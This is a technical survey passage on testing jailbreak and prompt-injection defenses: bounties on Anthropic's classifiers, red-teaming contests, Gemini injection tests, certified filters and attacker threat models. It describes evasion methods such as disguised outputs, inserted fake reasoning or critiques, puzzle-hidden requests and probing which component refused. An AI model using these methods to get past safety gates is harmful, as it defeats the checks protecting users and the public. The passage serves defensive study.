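A tester can treat the maximum number of rounds as the defender's effort and measure the attack success rate with limits of, for example, zero, one, two, four and eight rounds. The comparison should use the limit rather than the number of rounds each request used. In a loop with a gate, the worst drafts go through the most rounds, so grouping results by rounds used could make revision look harmful when it isn't. The rounds used are still worth recording, because an attacker who gets the first draft past the gate avoids revision, much as the "think less" attack avoids reasoning.

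Experiments that add rounds should also increase the attacker's budget and plot a separate curve for each budget. If one attempt succeeds with a small probability q, an attacker needs about 0.69/q independent attempts for an even chance of success. Doubling the rounds may halve q, but the attacker can cancel that by making twice as many attempts. An attacker who learns from replies needs fewer attempts. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), fixed injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks across seven browser agents, while attackers who could revise their injections over up to 64 attempts succeeded on 30.66% to 95.41%.

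Evaluators also have to optimize the attack again for each number of rounds. Otherwise the curve may show only that prompts built for a one-round loop don't transfer to an eight-round loop.

A tester can run the search twice, once showing the attacker only the released answers and once showing the drafts and critiques as well. If both runs are scored on the released answers, the difference between the scores shows how much the extra feedback helps the attacker. The tester can measure leakage separately by counting harmful text in the visible drafts and critiques.

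The curves for a loop may differ considerably from those for a reasoning model. A critic can start in a new conversation, without the user's prompt, and use all its computation for safety, so it needn't be affected by a decision the generator made at its first token. But developers train reasoning models to use long reasoning well, while many loops just resend the same instructions to the same model. Kim, Yuk and Cho saw little improvement after four rounds, and because the gate can err in any round, adding more rounds could even raise the attack success rate.

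## Human testing and deployed systems

Automated attacks are limited to methods that a researcher has programmed or trained into them. People can drop a failing method, borrow ideas from one another and look for weaknesses outside the model, such as a bug in the server. Some companies therefore pay outsiders to attack their defenses. Several of the contests below involved a gate much like the one in a critique-and-revise loop, but none involved the full loop.

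Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, are probably the most thoroughly attacked gate. In the original design, one classifier reads the prompt, and another reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it at any point. Anthropic generates their training examples from written rules, the "constitution" in the name. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports an invitation-only bounty on a prototype. An Anthropic web page with the same title (2025) describes a public demo that followed, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports bounties on later versions.

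Two other projects had more participants. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition in which people tried to make AI agents break their own rules. In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) studied an online game in which players try to get a password out of a chatbot.

| Test | Testers and effort | Prizes | What testers knew | Feedback | Success |
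|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | 405 invited, 183 active, about 4,720 hours | Up to $15,000 per report, $95,000 paid in all | The system's architecture | Which answers passed, then usually one retry | One jailbreak gets answers to all ten questions, with at least half the detail an unrestricted model gives |
| Anthropic, public demo | 339 people, about 3,700 hours in a week | $55,000, shared by four winners | The published method | An automatic grader's verdict | One jailbreak gets detailed answers to all eight questions |
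| Cunningham and colleagues, final system | About 1,736 hours, 198,000 attempts | Up to $35,000 | Sample questions and their grading criteria | Replies from the defended model | All eight questions, with at least half the detail |
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | Almost 2,000 people, 1.8 million attempts in a month | $171,800 | The scenario and the target behavior, but not which model | Live results | The agent breaks its policy in the specified way |
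| Pfister and colleagues | 15,448 players, 279,675 prompts | Access to the next level | A hint about each level's defense | The reply or a refusal message | The player enters the password |

### A bounty without a winner

Testers in the first bounty submitted 113 reports, and none met the goal. Nine reports got more than six of the ten questions answered with half the detail the unrestricted model gave. When Sharma and colleagues required full detail, no report got more than five answered. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a product.

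Many testers escalated gradually over several messages, a kind of human attack that Li, Han and colleagues studied in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024). But the highest-scoring reports mostly exploited the judge. Testers reworded a question until it was nearly innocent, or got the model to write so much that some of it matched the grading criteria. Sharma and colleagues believe many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest.

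One report initially looked like a winning entry, but an investigation found that the server had kept sending up to 128 tokens after the output classifier flagged the answer. Attacking the classifiers alone would not have revealed this bug. A critique-and-revise loop would have a similar problem if its server sent out a draft before the critic finished checking it.

The public demo had eight questions about chemical weapons, and nobody cleared all the levels in the first five days. Four entrants did so on the sixth and seventh days, one of them with a universal jailbreak, a single method that worked on every question. The automatic grader made the task easier than a real attack, because a real attacker would have to try out the instructions to learn whether they were right.

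The demo's result doesn't contradict the bounty's. Suppose testers find universal jailbreaks at random, at an average rate of r per hour. Then

```
P(no universal jailbreak in H hours) = e^(−rH)
```

With H = 4,720, this probability falls below 5% only if r is more than about one per 1,600 hours. The demo produced one in 3,700 hours, and at that rate the bounty could easily have produced none. The demo also used different questions and perhaps different classifiers.

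Hours are a rough measure of effort. Sharma and colleagues estimated them from usage logs and testers' reports, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417 hours. A hundred people who each give up after a day may find less than one expert who works for three months. The prizes also rewarded answers with only half the detail, so testers had little reason to look for anything better, and someone with a more valuable use for a working jailbreak might not report it. The testers knew the architecture but had to learn everything else by sending queries, so the bounty provides little evidence about an attacker who has the weights.

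Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, was disappointed that only a universal jailbreak counted, since one that worked on some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues chose this goal because a non-expert making a weapon would need reliable help with many steps. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting each step in detail, and the steps are independent, the chance of getting ten steps in detail is only 0.6^10, or 0.6%. That reasoning applies to a novice who starts from nothing, but an expert who lacks a single step needs only a partial jailbreak. More than 30 reports succeeded on the easiest question in the bounty, compared with four on the hardest.

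### Four versions of the classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues then found that attackers could get past a check that reads only the draft by having the model write in a disguised form that made sense only alongside the prompt. However, the disguise can lower the quality of the model's answers. Two attacks of this general kind cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a hard science test from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other.

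The remedy was an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt. Later versions save computation by using two stages, and only suspicious exchanges reach the classifier that needs more computation. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads the guarded model's internal values. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where the system combines the scores from both stages.

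A "high-risk" jailbreak in the table is one that got more than five of the eight questions answered at half detail.

| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
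| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Cunningham and colleagues call the final system the most robust because it had the fewest high-risk jailbreaks per attempt, but the numbers are too small to be sure. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, and would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The three newer systems together had eight in 993,000 attempts, which is better evidence of progress. For the last two systems, the researchers also replaced half the questions, changed the rewards and gave testers the grading criteria for sample questions, which may have made those tests more demanding.

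The two-stage system is the clearest case of a bounty making a system look safer than it was. No tester in the program found a universal jailbreak, but outside experts did, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. Individual winners could also be fast. Testers who found the four universal jailbreaks against the oldest system reported spending an average of 27 hours on each.

In the final design, the probe's scores on the testers' jailbreak attempts were less correlated with the larger classifier's scores than the scores of two separate language-model classifiers were with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. A critic that reads the generator's internal values may therefore make mistakes that are more independent than those of a second model reading the same text. However, Cunningham and colleagues measured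 this on saved attempts that nobody had written to fool the probe.

### What a crowd can find

In the agent competition, 22 models played assistants in 44 scenarios, such as a medical clerk who must not reveal other patients' records. Participants broke every model on every target behavior, succeeding more than 62,000 times. An automatic judge made the first decisions, and government experts handled appeals. Attacks through planted text succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

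The organizers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them on 19 models, some of which had not been in the competition. One attempt produced a violation on 20% to 60% of the behaviors, depending on the model, and ten attempts did so on nearly all of them for most models. Jain and colleagues succeeded much less often (11.8%) when they replayed an automated attacker's sequences on other models. The competition's attacks may transfer better because the organizers picked the best ones from a large crowd.

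More capable models were not consistently more robust in the competition. Extended reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly and o3-mini hardly at all, which fits the mixed results on reasoning length.

A common trick was to insert text that looked like the model's own reasoning, in which the request was already approved. Someone attacking a critique-and-revise loop could similarly insert a fake critique with no objections. A tester should check whether the reviser can distinguish the fake critique from the real one.

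### Defenses that remember earlier attempts

Gandalf's players face a series of defenses. One searches the text for forbidden strings, another uses a second call to the same language model to check the prompt and the answer, and a third gives the chatbot stricter instructions. The last level combines all three. Pfister and colleagues randomly assigned players to different models, tasks and orders of the middle levels, which makes comparisons fairer than in most games. Everyone who reached the last level had already beaten each defense separately, yet only 2.9% to 6.4% of them beat the combination, depending on the task. Some of the others may have quit out of boredom, since there was no prize.

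Each defense in the game checks one message at a time. Pfister and colleagues also simulated a defense that ends the session once it has flagged a set number of messages. With a limit of three, the combined defense would have stopped 75% of the attacks that had got past every individual check. Attackers usually fail several times before they find an attack that works, and the failures that get flagged count toward the limit.

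If the system flags each of a person's n messages with independent probability p, the chance that it ends the session at a limit of T flags is

```
P(session ended) = Σ_(k=T..n) C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n−k)
```

With T = 3, an attacker whose messages are flagged half the time has a 95% chance of being cut off within ten messages. An ordinary user with a flag rate of 1% has a 1.4% chance of being cut off over 50 messages, but a chemist whose harmless questions are flagged 10% of the time has an 89% chance. Such a limit works well only if the gate rarely flags harmless questions from people who work on sensitive subjects.

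The 75% figure comes from replaying old sessions. The players didn't know that a third flag would end the game, so they had no reason to avoid flags. Had they known, they might have practiced on another model or opened a new session.

The game also showed that the stricter instructions made the chatbot's answers to ordinary requests noticeably shorter, even when it didn't refuse. Counting refusals doesn't capture this harm, and a reviser could cause similar harm.

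### Static and adaptive tests of Gemini

Google has tested defenses on its own production models with automated attacks. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied instructions planted to make Gemini send a user's private information to the attacker. Gemini reads an email or a calendar entry containing the attacker's text, and the attack succeeds only if Gemini then calls the right function with the right information. A program can check this, so no model judge is involved. The attacker doesn't know the user's earlier conversation, so has to write one text that works across many possible conversations.

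Shi and colleagues tried eight defenses on Gemini 2.0, including one in which the model reviews its own response. They optimized three automated attacks first against the undefended model (the static version) and then against each defense (the adaptive version). The adaptive version did at least as well as the static one in 16 of the 24 combinations of attack and defense. The static version did better in the other eight, probably because the defense made promising attempts harder to identify during the search. Obfuscated gradients had misled testers of image classifiers in a similar way. A tester should therefore run both versions and report whichever succeeds more often.

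Google then trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks. On 1,799 prompts containing attacks built for Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% to 18%. New attacks optimized against Gemini 2.5 were much more successful in some cases. The table gives the share of test conversations in which the best attack text obtained a passport number.

| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
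|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP, which branches out many rewrites and prunes the weak ones | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic, in which one model writes and another suggests improvements | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search, which adds random tokens | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The difference between the 18% and 94.6% rates doesn't measure the effect of adapting the attack, because the 18% covers five other tools and three kinds of private data, while the 94.6% is the highest of the six rates for Gemini 2.5 in the table. Still, anyone who had relied on the old attacks, or on Beam Search alone, would have badly overrated the new model. The training data included the email function but not the calendar function, which may partly explain why TAP still worked so well on the calendar function.

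One of the best defenses was a simple warning, placed after the untrusted text, not to reveal private information. TAP succeeded against it 10.8% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. The warning forbids what the attacker wanted in this test, and it could get in the way when a user wants to share something private. Shi and colleagues suspect it would do worse against more complex attacks.

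### Figures that developers publish

A system card is the report a developer publishes with a new model. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 separates prompt-injection results by setting, number of attempts and safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, the attack failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

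These figures show that a single-attempt success rate can badly mislead in either direction. The 17.8% rate greatly understates the risk from a persistent attacker. But if every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would succeed within 25 attempts 99% of the time, and the measured rate was still well below 99% after 200 attempts. Some cases must be much harder than others, so nobody can calculate the long-run rate from the single-attempt rate.

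Digital Applied (2026), a consulting agency, quotes an adaptive-attack success rate of 0.41% in coding for the newer Claude Fable 5, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. How strong the defense is depends on what Anthropic counted. If 0.41% is the share of scenarios broken within 200 attempts, the defense is very strong. If it is the share of single attempts that worked, an attacker making 200 independent attempts at that rate would succeed at least once 56% of the time.

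OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of jailbreaks for hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates don't measure how often someone who keeps rewording a request will succeed. They also cover only one layer of the defense, since OpenAI runs separate classifiers and later reviews.

### What live operation adds

The contests left out much of what an operator can do. In the demo, Anthropic kept the classifiers unchanged all week so people could study them. In normal operation, it could investigate users who repeatedly set off the classifiers, and update the classifiers when someone found a way past them. OpenAI applies more conservative limits to accounts it considers high-risk.

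Account bans and rate limits make it harder to search for jailbreaks. Testers needed about 53,000 attempts per high-risk jailbreak against the oldest system in the comparison by Cunningham and colleagues. An attacker could hardly make that many from one ordinary account without attracting attention, but might spread them over many accounts or develop the method on another model. Bans do much less against a finished jailbreak, because someone who copies it may need only one attempt. In a prompt injection attack, a ban can even punish the victim, who owns the account.

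Patching works against copied jailbreaks if the operator learns about them. OpenAI reruns jailbreaks from earlier testing periods on each new model to check that they still fail, and adds new automated attacks. By then the old jailbreaks are a static test, useful mainly for detecting when a fix has stopped working.

Logs also let an operator review conversations afterward, using slower and more careful methods than a live gate allows. A review can't take back an answer, but it may stop someone who needs help with many more steps. In June 2026, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak, saying that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information already in public sources. Anthropic also reviewed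 recent usage and, according to SecurityWeek, found no evidence that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to produce truly dangerous content. However, Anthropic was judging its own safeguards, and a disguise good enough to fool the classifiers might have escaped the review too.

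## What can be proved about filters, critics and loops

Even a bounty with thousands of hours of attempts tests only the attacks people tried. A proof can cover every attack of a certain kind, including ones nobody has invented yet, as long as its assumptions hold, but for language models the assumptions are usually the problem.

### Erasing what the attacker added

Suppose a filter recognizes a harmful request P, but an attacker appends a string s that makes the filter pass it. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, counter this with a procedure called erase-and-check. It runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to d tokens:

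```
E_i = the prompt without its last i tokens
reject the prompt if the filter flags any of E_0, E_1, ..., E_d
```

If s has at most d tokens, one of these versions is exactly P. The filter flags P, so the procedure rejects P + s. This holds however the attacker found s, even if the attacker had the filter's weights. The share of harmful requests that erase-and-check catches under any such attack is therefore at least the share that the filter catches with no attack, which a tester can measure directly.

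With Llama 2 as the filter, that share was 92% on AdvBench. With DistilBERT, a much smaller classifier trained for the purpose, it was 100% of 120 test requests. Both versions passed at least 97% of safe prompts. Without the erasing, the DistilBERT filter caught none of the harmful requests once GCG had added 12 tokens.

The number of extra checks depends on where the attacker may put up to d extra tokens. If they must form a suffix, the filter needs d extra checks. For a prompt of n tokens, the number grows roughly as n·d if they form one block anywhere in the prompt, and as n^d if they can be scattered. A 100-token prompt with up to six scattered tokens needs about 1.3 billion checks. Even on the short prompts Kumar and colleagues used, checking for six scattered tokens took 28 seconds per prompt. More checks also make the filter more likely to flag a harmless prompt.

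The guarantee holds only if the original request appears unchanged in the prompt. A jailbreak that rewords the request, as PAIR does, leaves no original text to recover. A certificate for 20 tokens also doesn't cover a 300-token string, the length that one attack needed in the Purple Problem.

A critic could apply the same procedure to drafts. Brown and colleagues got past their critic by having the generator include misleading text in its answer. If that text were a short block, erasing it would recover a draft that the critic might have flagged.

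Newer certificates also cover single components. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) certifies a model against a bounded number of changed tokens. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) verifies safety classifiers over whole regions of harmful inputs. Certified coverage at the best threshold ranges from 55% to 90%, depending on the classifier.

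### Voting over damaged copies

GCG's strings are fragile, and a few typos often ruin them. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, use this by making N copies of the prompt, changing a percentage of the characters in each at random, and running the model on all of them. The defense returns an answer that agrees with the majority on whether to comply. If a single copy stops the attack with probability b, the vote stops it with probability

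```
Σ_(t=⌈N/2⌉..N)  C(N, t) · b^t · (1 − b)^(N−t)
```

Voting among ten copies improves a good defense, from b = 0.9 to more than 99.9%, but worsens a bad one, from b = 0.3 to 15%.

To calculate b, Robey and colleagues assume that an attack is "k-unstable", meaning that it fails if and only if at least k characters of the added string change. Then b is the probability that at least k of the random changes fall within that string.

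Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on two 7-billion-parameter models and found no such cutoff. For GCG on Llama 2, the success rate after k changes was roughly

```
0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013
```

so a little over 1% of attacks kept working however many characters changed. PAIR's success fell more slowly and leveled off higher, presumably because a persuasive paragraph with typos is still persuasive. Robey and colleagues' own results fit this. SmoothLLM cut GCG's success rate below 1% but only halved PAIR's on Vicuna and GPT-4.

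Kumarappan and Mehrotra propose a weaker assumption, that after k or more changes an attack works with probability at most ε. They choose k = 6 and ε = 0.05 from their curve. But the curve averages over many attack strings, while the guarantee holds only if ε is right for the particular string the attacker sends. Suppose 5% of strings survive any typos and the rest never do. The average is still 5%, but no number of copies will stop the strings that survive. An informed attacker would look for those strings, and the threat model leaves out attackers who adapt to the random changes. Robey and colleagues tried an adaptive version of GCG, which did no better than the ordinary one. That may mean the defense is strong, or that the adaptive attack was poor, as with several image defenses.

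One later version adds a rewriting step. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, damage each copy of the prompt and then repair it, for example by correcting the spelling or paraphrasing. They prove that the vote stops the attack with probability at least 1 − ε if

```
b ≥ 1/2 + √( ln(1/ε) / (2N) )
```

For ten copies and ε = 0.05, a single copy must already stop the attack 89% of the time. The proof does not show that it does, since b depends on what the attacker wrote.

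### Why no filter can recognize every harmful text

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives two arguments against filters that judge text by its meaning. The first is about programs. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will behave in a given way, so no filter can correctly sort all programs into malicious and harmless. The paper acknowledges that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have finite memory. A filter could also refuse every program it can't verify, though it would then refuse some harmless ones.

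Their second argument works for outputs of limited length. It assumes that the model can encode its answer in any way the user describes, and that the user can decode it. Encoding loses no information, so an encoded harmful answer should be just as forbidden as the original.

For any permitted text x and any forbidden text y, some one-to-one code turns y into x, and a user who knows the code can read y from x. A filter given only x can't rule this out, so it has to forbid x. Since x could be any permitted text, the filter must forbid everything or permit everything.

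This rules out a perfect filter that doesn't know the user's code, but it is little help in estimating how often a real filter fails. A code that turns one particular set of harmful instructions into a soup recipe is useless to an attacker, because whoever wrote the code already had the instructions. Encryption works on any text but usually produces gibberish, which a gate can refuse. A critic that also reads the prompt may see the instructions for encoding, and Anthropic developed its exchange classifier in response to disguised answers of roughly this kind.

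Glukhov and colleagues also describe "mosaic prompts", in which a user requests harmless pieces in separate conversations and then assembles them into something harmful. A critic that judges every answer correctly still can't stop this, because no single answer is harmful. Glukhov and colleagues recommend access controls and user monitoring, which can cover multiple conversations.

### Hiding a request from a weaker filter

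Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, ask what happens when a filter has less time to compute than the model it protects. They use a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make and slow to solve. The standard example is to compute

```
r^(2^t) mod n,   where n = p · q
```

for two large primes p and q. Without the primes, the only known way is to square r over and over, t times in a row. Whoever chose the primes can first reduce the exponent modulo (p − 1)(q − 1) and finish almost at once.

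In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request with a puzzle's solution as the key, which produces what look like random bits. The attacker feeds these bits to a program that uses random bits to choose the words of innocent prompts, so the finished prompt reads like any other. A specially built model recovers the bits from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and obeys it. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve the puzzle in time or distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

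Ball and colleagues prove several versions, all under cryptographic assumptions.

| What the filter does | How powerful it may be | What the proof needs |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects prompts | Much faster than the model | A specially built model |
| Rejects prompts | Any practical running time | A model that shares a secret key with the attacker or publishes a key |
| Rejects answers | May run longer than the model | Harm that is itself too hard to compute |
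| Edits prompts | Efficient, and limited to certain edits | A watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in text) that survives those edits |

The results show that there are models such filters can't protect. They don't show that ordinary models are like this, so the paper's conclusion that external filters cannot achieve safety goes further than its theorems. Ball and colleagues concede that their first model is contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have later become real ones, such as the flaw that let someone steal over $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016.

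The first result no longer applies to a critic as strong as the generator, because the critic also has time to solve the puzzle, though it would still have to notice that there is one. A critic that reads the draft has an easier job, since the generator has already solved the puzzle and the draft contains the harmful answer in readable form unless the attacker had it encoded.

The result on answers applies even to a critic stronger than the generator, but only when nobody could practically recognize the harm from the text. Ball and colleagues' example is a complex business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. The theorem doesn't cover instructions that an expert would recognize as dangerous. It also doesn't cover a reviser that writes a new answer, because the result on editing is about prompts. These proofs also assume that the filter can't see the generator's internal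 values, but a probe like the one in Anthropic's latest classifiers reads them.

### When critiques improve answers

Limits on filters don't settle whether a loop makes answers better. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Understanding of Self-Correction through In-context Alignment* (a different team from the one behind SELFDEFEND), study a toy task in which the right answer is a linear function of the question. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, sees several attempted answers with a critic's score for each. They prove that suitable weights exist for it to use those scores much as training would. With two attempts, one step amounts to

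```
new answer = old answer + c · (y_1 − y_2),   c > 0
```

where y_1 is the attempt that the critic scored higher. The answer moves toward y_1 and away from y_2. If the critic has the order backward, it moves the wrong way.

The proof doesn't show that training produces such weights, but experiments on real models fit its main prediction. On questions that test for social bias, Vicuna-7B improved more where its self-checks were more accurate. It benefited from up to three rounds of correct critiques, but got worse after about one round of its own. A 1.8-billion-parameter model couldn't correct itself even with correct critiques.

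Wang and colleagues also tested one round of checking and rewriting against jailbreaks. On Vicuna, GCG's success rate fell from 95% to 1%, and AutoDAN's from 91% to 29%. On Llama 2, every attack's success rate fell to 0%, but a simple safety reminder in the prompt had the same effect. They report that the self-checks were nearly always right. If that was also true for AutoDAN, most of its remaining successes came from the rewriting step, which was also the weak step in Kim, Yuk and Cho's loop. The attacks targeted the model's refusals, not its self-check, so this is another static result.

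A simpler model shows why extra rounds can hurt. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, study loops that repair plans and solutions to problems. In terms of safety, let r be the chance that a revision makes a harmful draft harmless, and h the chance that it makes a harmless draft harmful. If the loop revises every draft, the share of harmless drafts Q changes each round by

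```
Q_(t+1) = (1 − h) · Q_t + r · (1 − Q_t)
```

and tends toward r/(r + h). With r = 0.6 and h = 0.02, that is about 97%. The loop would greatly improve a generator whose drafts are harmless 80% of the time, and would damage one at 99%. In one deliberately difficult mathematics test, Wu and colleagues did 60.6 percentage points better by stopping when another repair was no longer worth the risk than by always running five rounds.

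Both theories treat the critic's mistakes as random, but an attacker picks prompts where the critic ranks drafts wrongly or r is close to zero.

### What it would take to certify a loop

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have certified a complete critique-and-revise loop against jailbreaks. *The 4/δ Bound* (2025) studies a similar loop, between a language model and a formal program verifier. It proves that the loop needs about 4/δ steps to finish, where δ is the chance of progress at each step, but the critic is a mathematical tool and there is no attacker. *C-SafeGen* (2026) gives risk bounds for text that a guardrail checks during generation. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) certifies how often a model-based gate misses attacks, but not against attackers who try many times. In a separate test with up to 100 tries, at most 7% of the attacks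 got through.

A bound for a whole loop would in fact be easy to get from a good enough gate. Suppose the gate passes any harmful text with probability at most m, whatever the text and whatever came before it. With T revisions and a refusal as the fallback, the gate makes at most T + 1 decisions, so

```
P(harmful answer released) ≤ (T + 1) · m
```

however bad the generator, critic and reviser are. With m = 0.1% and four revisions, the bound is 0.5% per attempt.

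The hard part is m, which has to hold for the worst text an attacker can produce. A gate with no randomness either always passes a given text or never does, so its m is 0 or 1. An average accuracy of 99% cannot be used in place of m.

m can be 0 if harm is defined narrowly enough. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a program that searches each answer for known secret values, and 15,000 attacks produced no leaks. An exact search could still miss a secret that the model has encoded, as Glukhov and colleagues' argument implies.

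### Limiting what the system can do

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, protects an AI agent from planted instructions by restricting which actions untrusted text can cause, so it avoids having to judge the text. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, one model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second, quarantined model reads the untrusted material and can only fill in values that the plan needs. The software that runs the program tags each value with its source and who may read it, then checks those tags against security policies before the agent uses a tool.

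Suppose a user tells the agent to send a report to the address in an email. Text planted in the email can't make the agent delete files, because the plan has no such step. But it can supply a different address, and then a policy has to block the message because the new recipient isn't allowed to read the report.

According to *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), the plan is protected as long as the quarantined model controls no part of the sequence of steps. Protection of the data depends on the policies. When *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with its policies off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded. Two other attacks succeeded on a task whose user wanted the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely, because the planner wrote a program that would carry out whatever the file contained. With the policies on, every attack failed, but the agent also completed far fewer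 tasks.

The software also has gaps. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents, acknowledges that untrusted data can still influence which of the plan's existing branches the program takes. The software can also keep labeling a value as trusted even when that value depends on an untrusted condition.

CaMeL therefore guarantees that the agent won't take actions outside the plan and, if the policies are right and the tags are accurate, that it won't send data to the wrong place. It doesn't stop planted text from putting a false claim into a summary. It also doesn't protect a user who tells the agent to pay whatever a document says to pay, which CaMeL's designers place outside their threat model. It doesn't protect against jailbreaks either, because CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, and a user who wants dangerous instructions gets them as text, which requires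 no forbidden action.

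## Which attackers a standard evaluation should include

Nobody has certified a complete critique-and-revise loop against jailbreaks, so operators have to rely on tests, each of which covers one kind of attacker. An attacker who "knows how the defense works" might have read a blog post about the critic or have a copy of its weights. Researchers disagree about how much knowledge a fair evaluation should assume.

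### What an attacker may know and see

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) call for more precise descriptions of attackers. Their poster for the paper shows how loosely researchers use the standard labels. Two papers describe a "white-box" attacker, but only one of them gives that attacker the training data. A third paper uses "gray-box" for an attacker who has almost everything except the training data.

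It is clearer to describe the attacker of a loop one item at a time.

| What varies | Least favorable to the attacker | Most favorable to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Doesn't know that there is a critic | Knows every role, the order of steps and the fallback |
| Critic's prompt and rules | Unknown | Has the exact text and the gate's threshold |
| Weights | None | Has the weights of every component |
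| Scores | Hidden | Sees the gate's score for every draft |
| Drafts and critiques | Hidden | Can read them all |
| Stage that blocked a request | All refusals look alike | Can tell which component refused |
| Number of rounds | Hidden | Sees the count |
| Query budget | One attempt | No limit |
| Computation | A laptop | A cluster of GPUs |
| Practice | None | Has an exact copy of the loop |

Attackers who know more about a defense don't always have more queries. Someone who has read the source code of an open project may have only a few queries to the operator's server, compared with thousands for an attacker who knows nothing about the design.

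Feedback matters most early in a search, when nearly every attempt fails. The average information in a reply, in bits, is

```
H = − Σ p_i · log2(p_i)
```

where p_i is the probability of each possible reply. If the system refuses 99 attempts in 100 and all refusals look alike, a reply carries about 0.08 bits. If the attacker can also tell whether the generator or the gate refused, and each is responsible for half the refusals, a reply carries about 1.07 bits, or 13 times as much. Not all of that information is useful, but it at least tells the attacker which component to work on.

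An attacker can also infer the number of rounds from the response time, because every round adds a critique and a rewrite. Query access varies too. NIST notes that some services let users adjust how random the output is, and some return token probabilities with the text.

*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) arranges several of these items in a grid for a model with one filter on its input and another on its output. One axis is how much of each component the attacker can see. With black-box access, a filter returns only "accept" or "reject", and with white-box access the attacker also gets scores and can compute gradients. The other axis is the extent to which the attacker can access each component separately.

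| Access | What the attacker can do | How it might arise | Equivalent in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separable | Run each component alone | The company also offers its filter as a moderation service | Send any text straight to the critic |
| Semi-separable | Query only the whole system, but tell which component blocked the request | Refusals differ in wording or timing | Tell whether the generator or the gate refused |
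| Inseparable | See only the final result | Refusals are indistinguishable | See only the released answer or a uniform refusal |

McKenzie and colleagues tested attacks on their best pipeline using a set of especially dangerous requests. Generic attacks succeeded 0% of the time. Attacks that targeted the pipeline's components succeeded 71% of the time with semi-separable black-box access, and attacks prepared on a different pipeline succeeded 33% of the time. The 33% slightly overstates what an attacker could do without any access to the target, because the researchers chose among candidate attacks by checking them on the target's separate components. On the other hand, they set the filters to refuse 15% of harmless requests, which is stricter than most products could tolerate.

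Semi-separable access was realistic at the time. McKenzie and colleagues report that an attacker could see from Claude Opus 4's programming interface which component had blocked a request, and could infer it for GPT-5. They recommend making all refusals look alike and running every stage even after an early one has flagged the request, so that response times reveal less. A critique-and-revise loop could do the equivalent by running the maximum number of rounds on every request or by delaying quick replies, but ordinary users would notice the slower responses.

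### Assume the attacker knows everything

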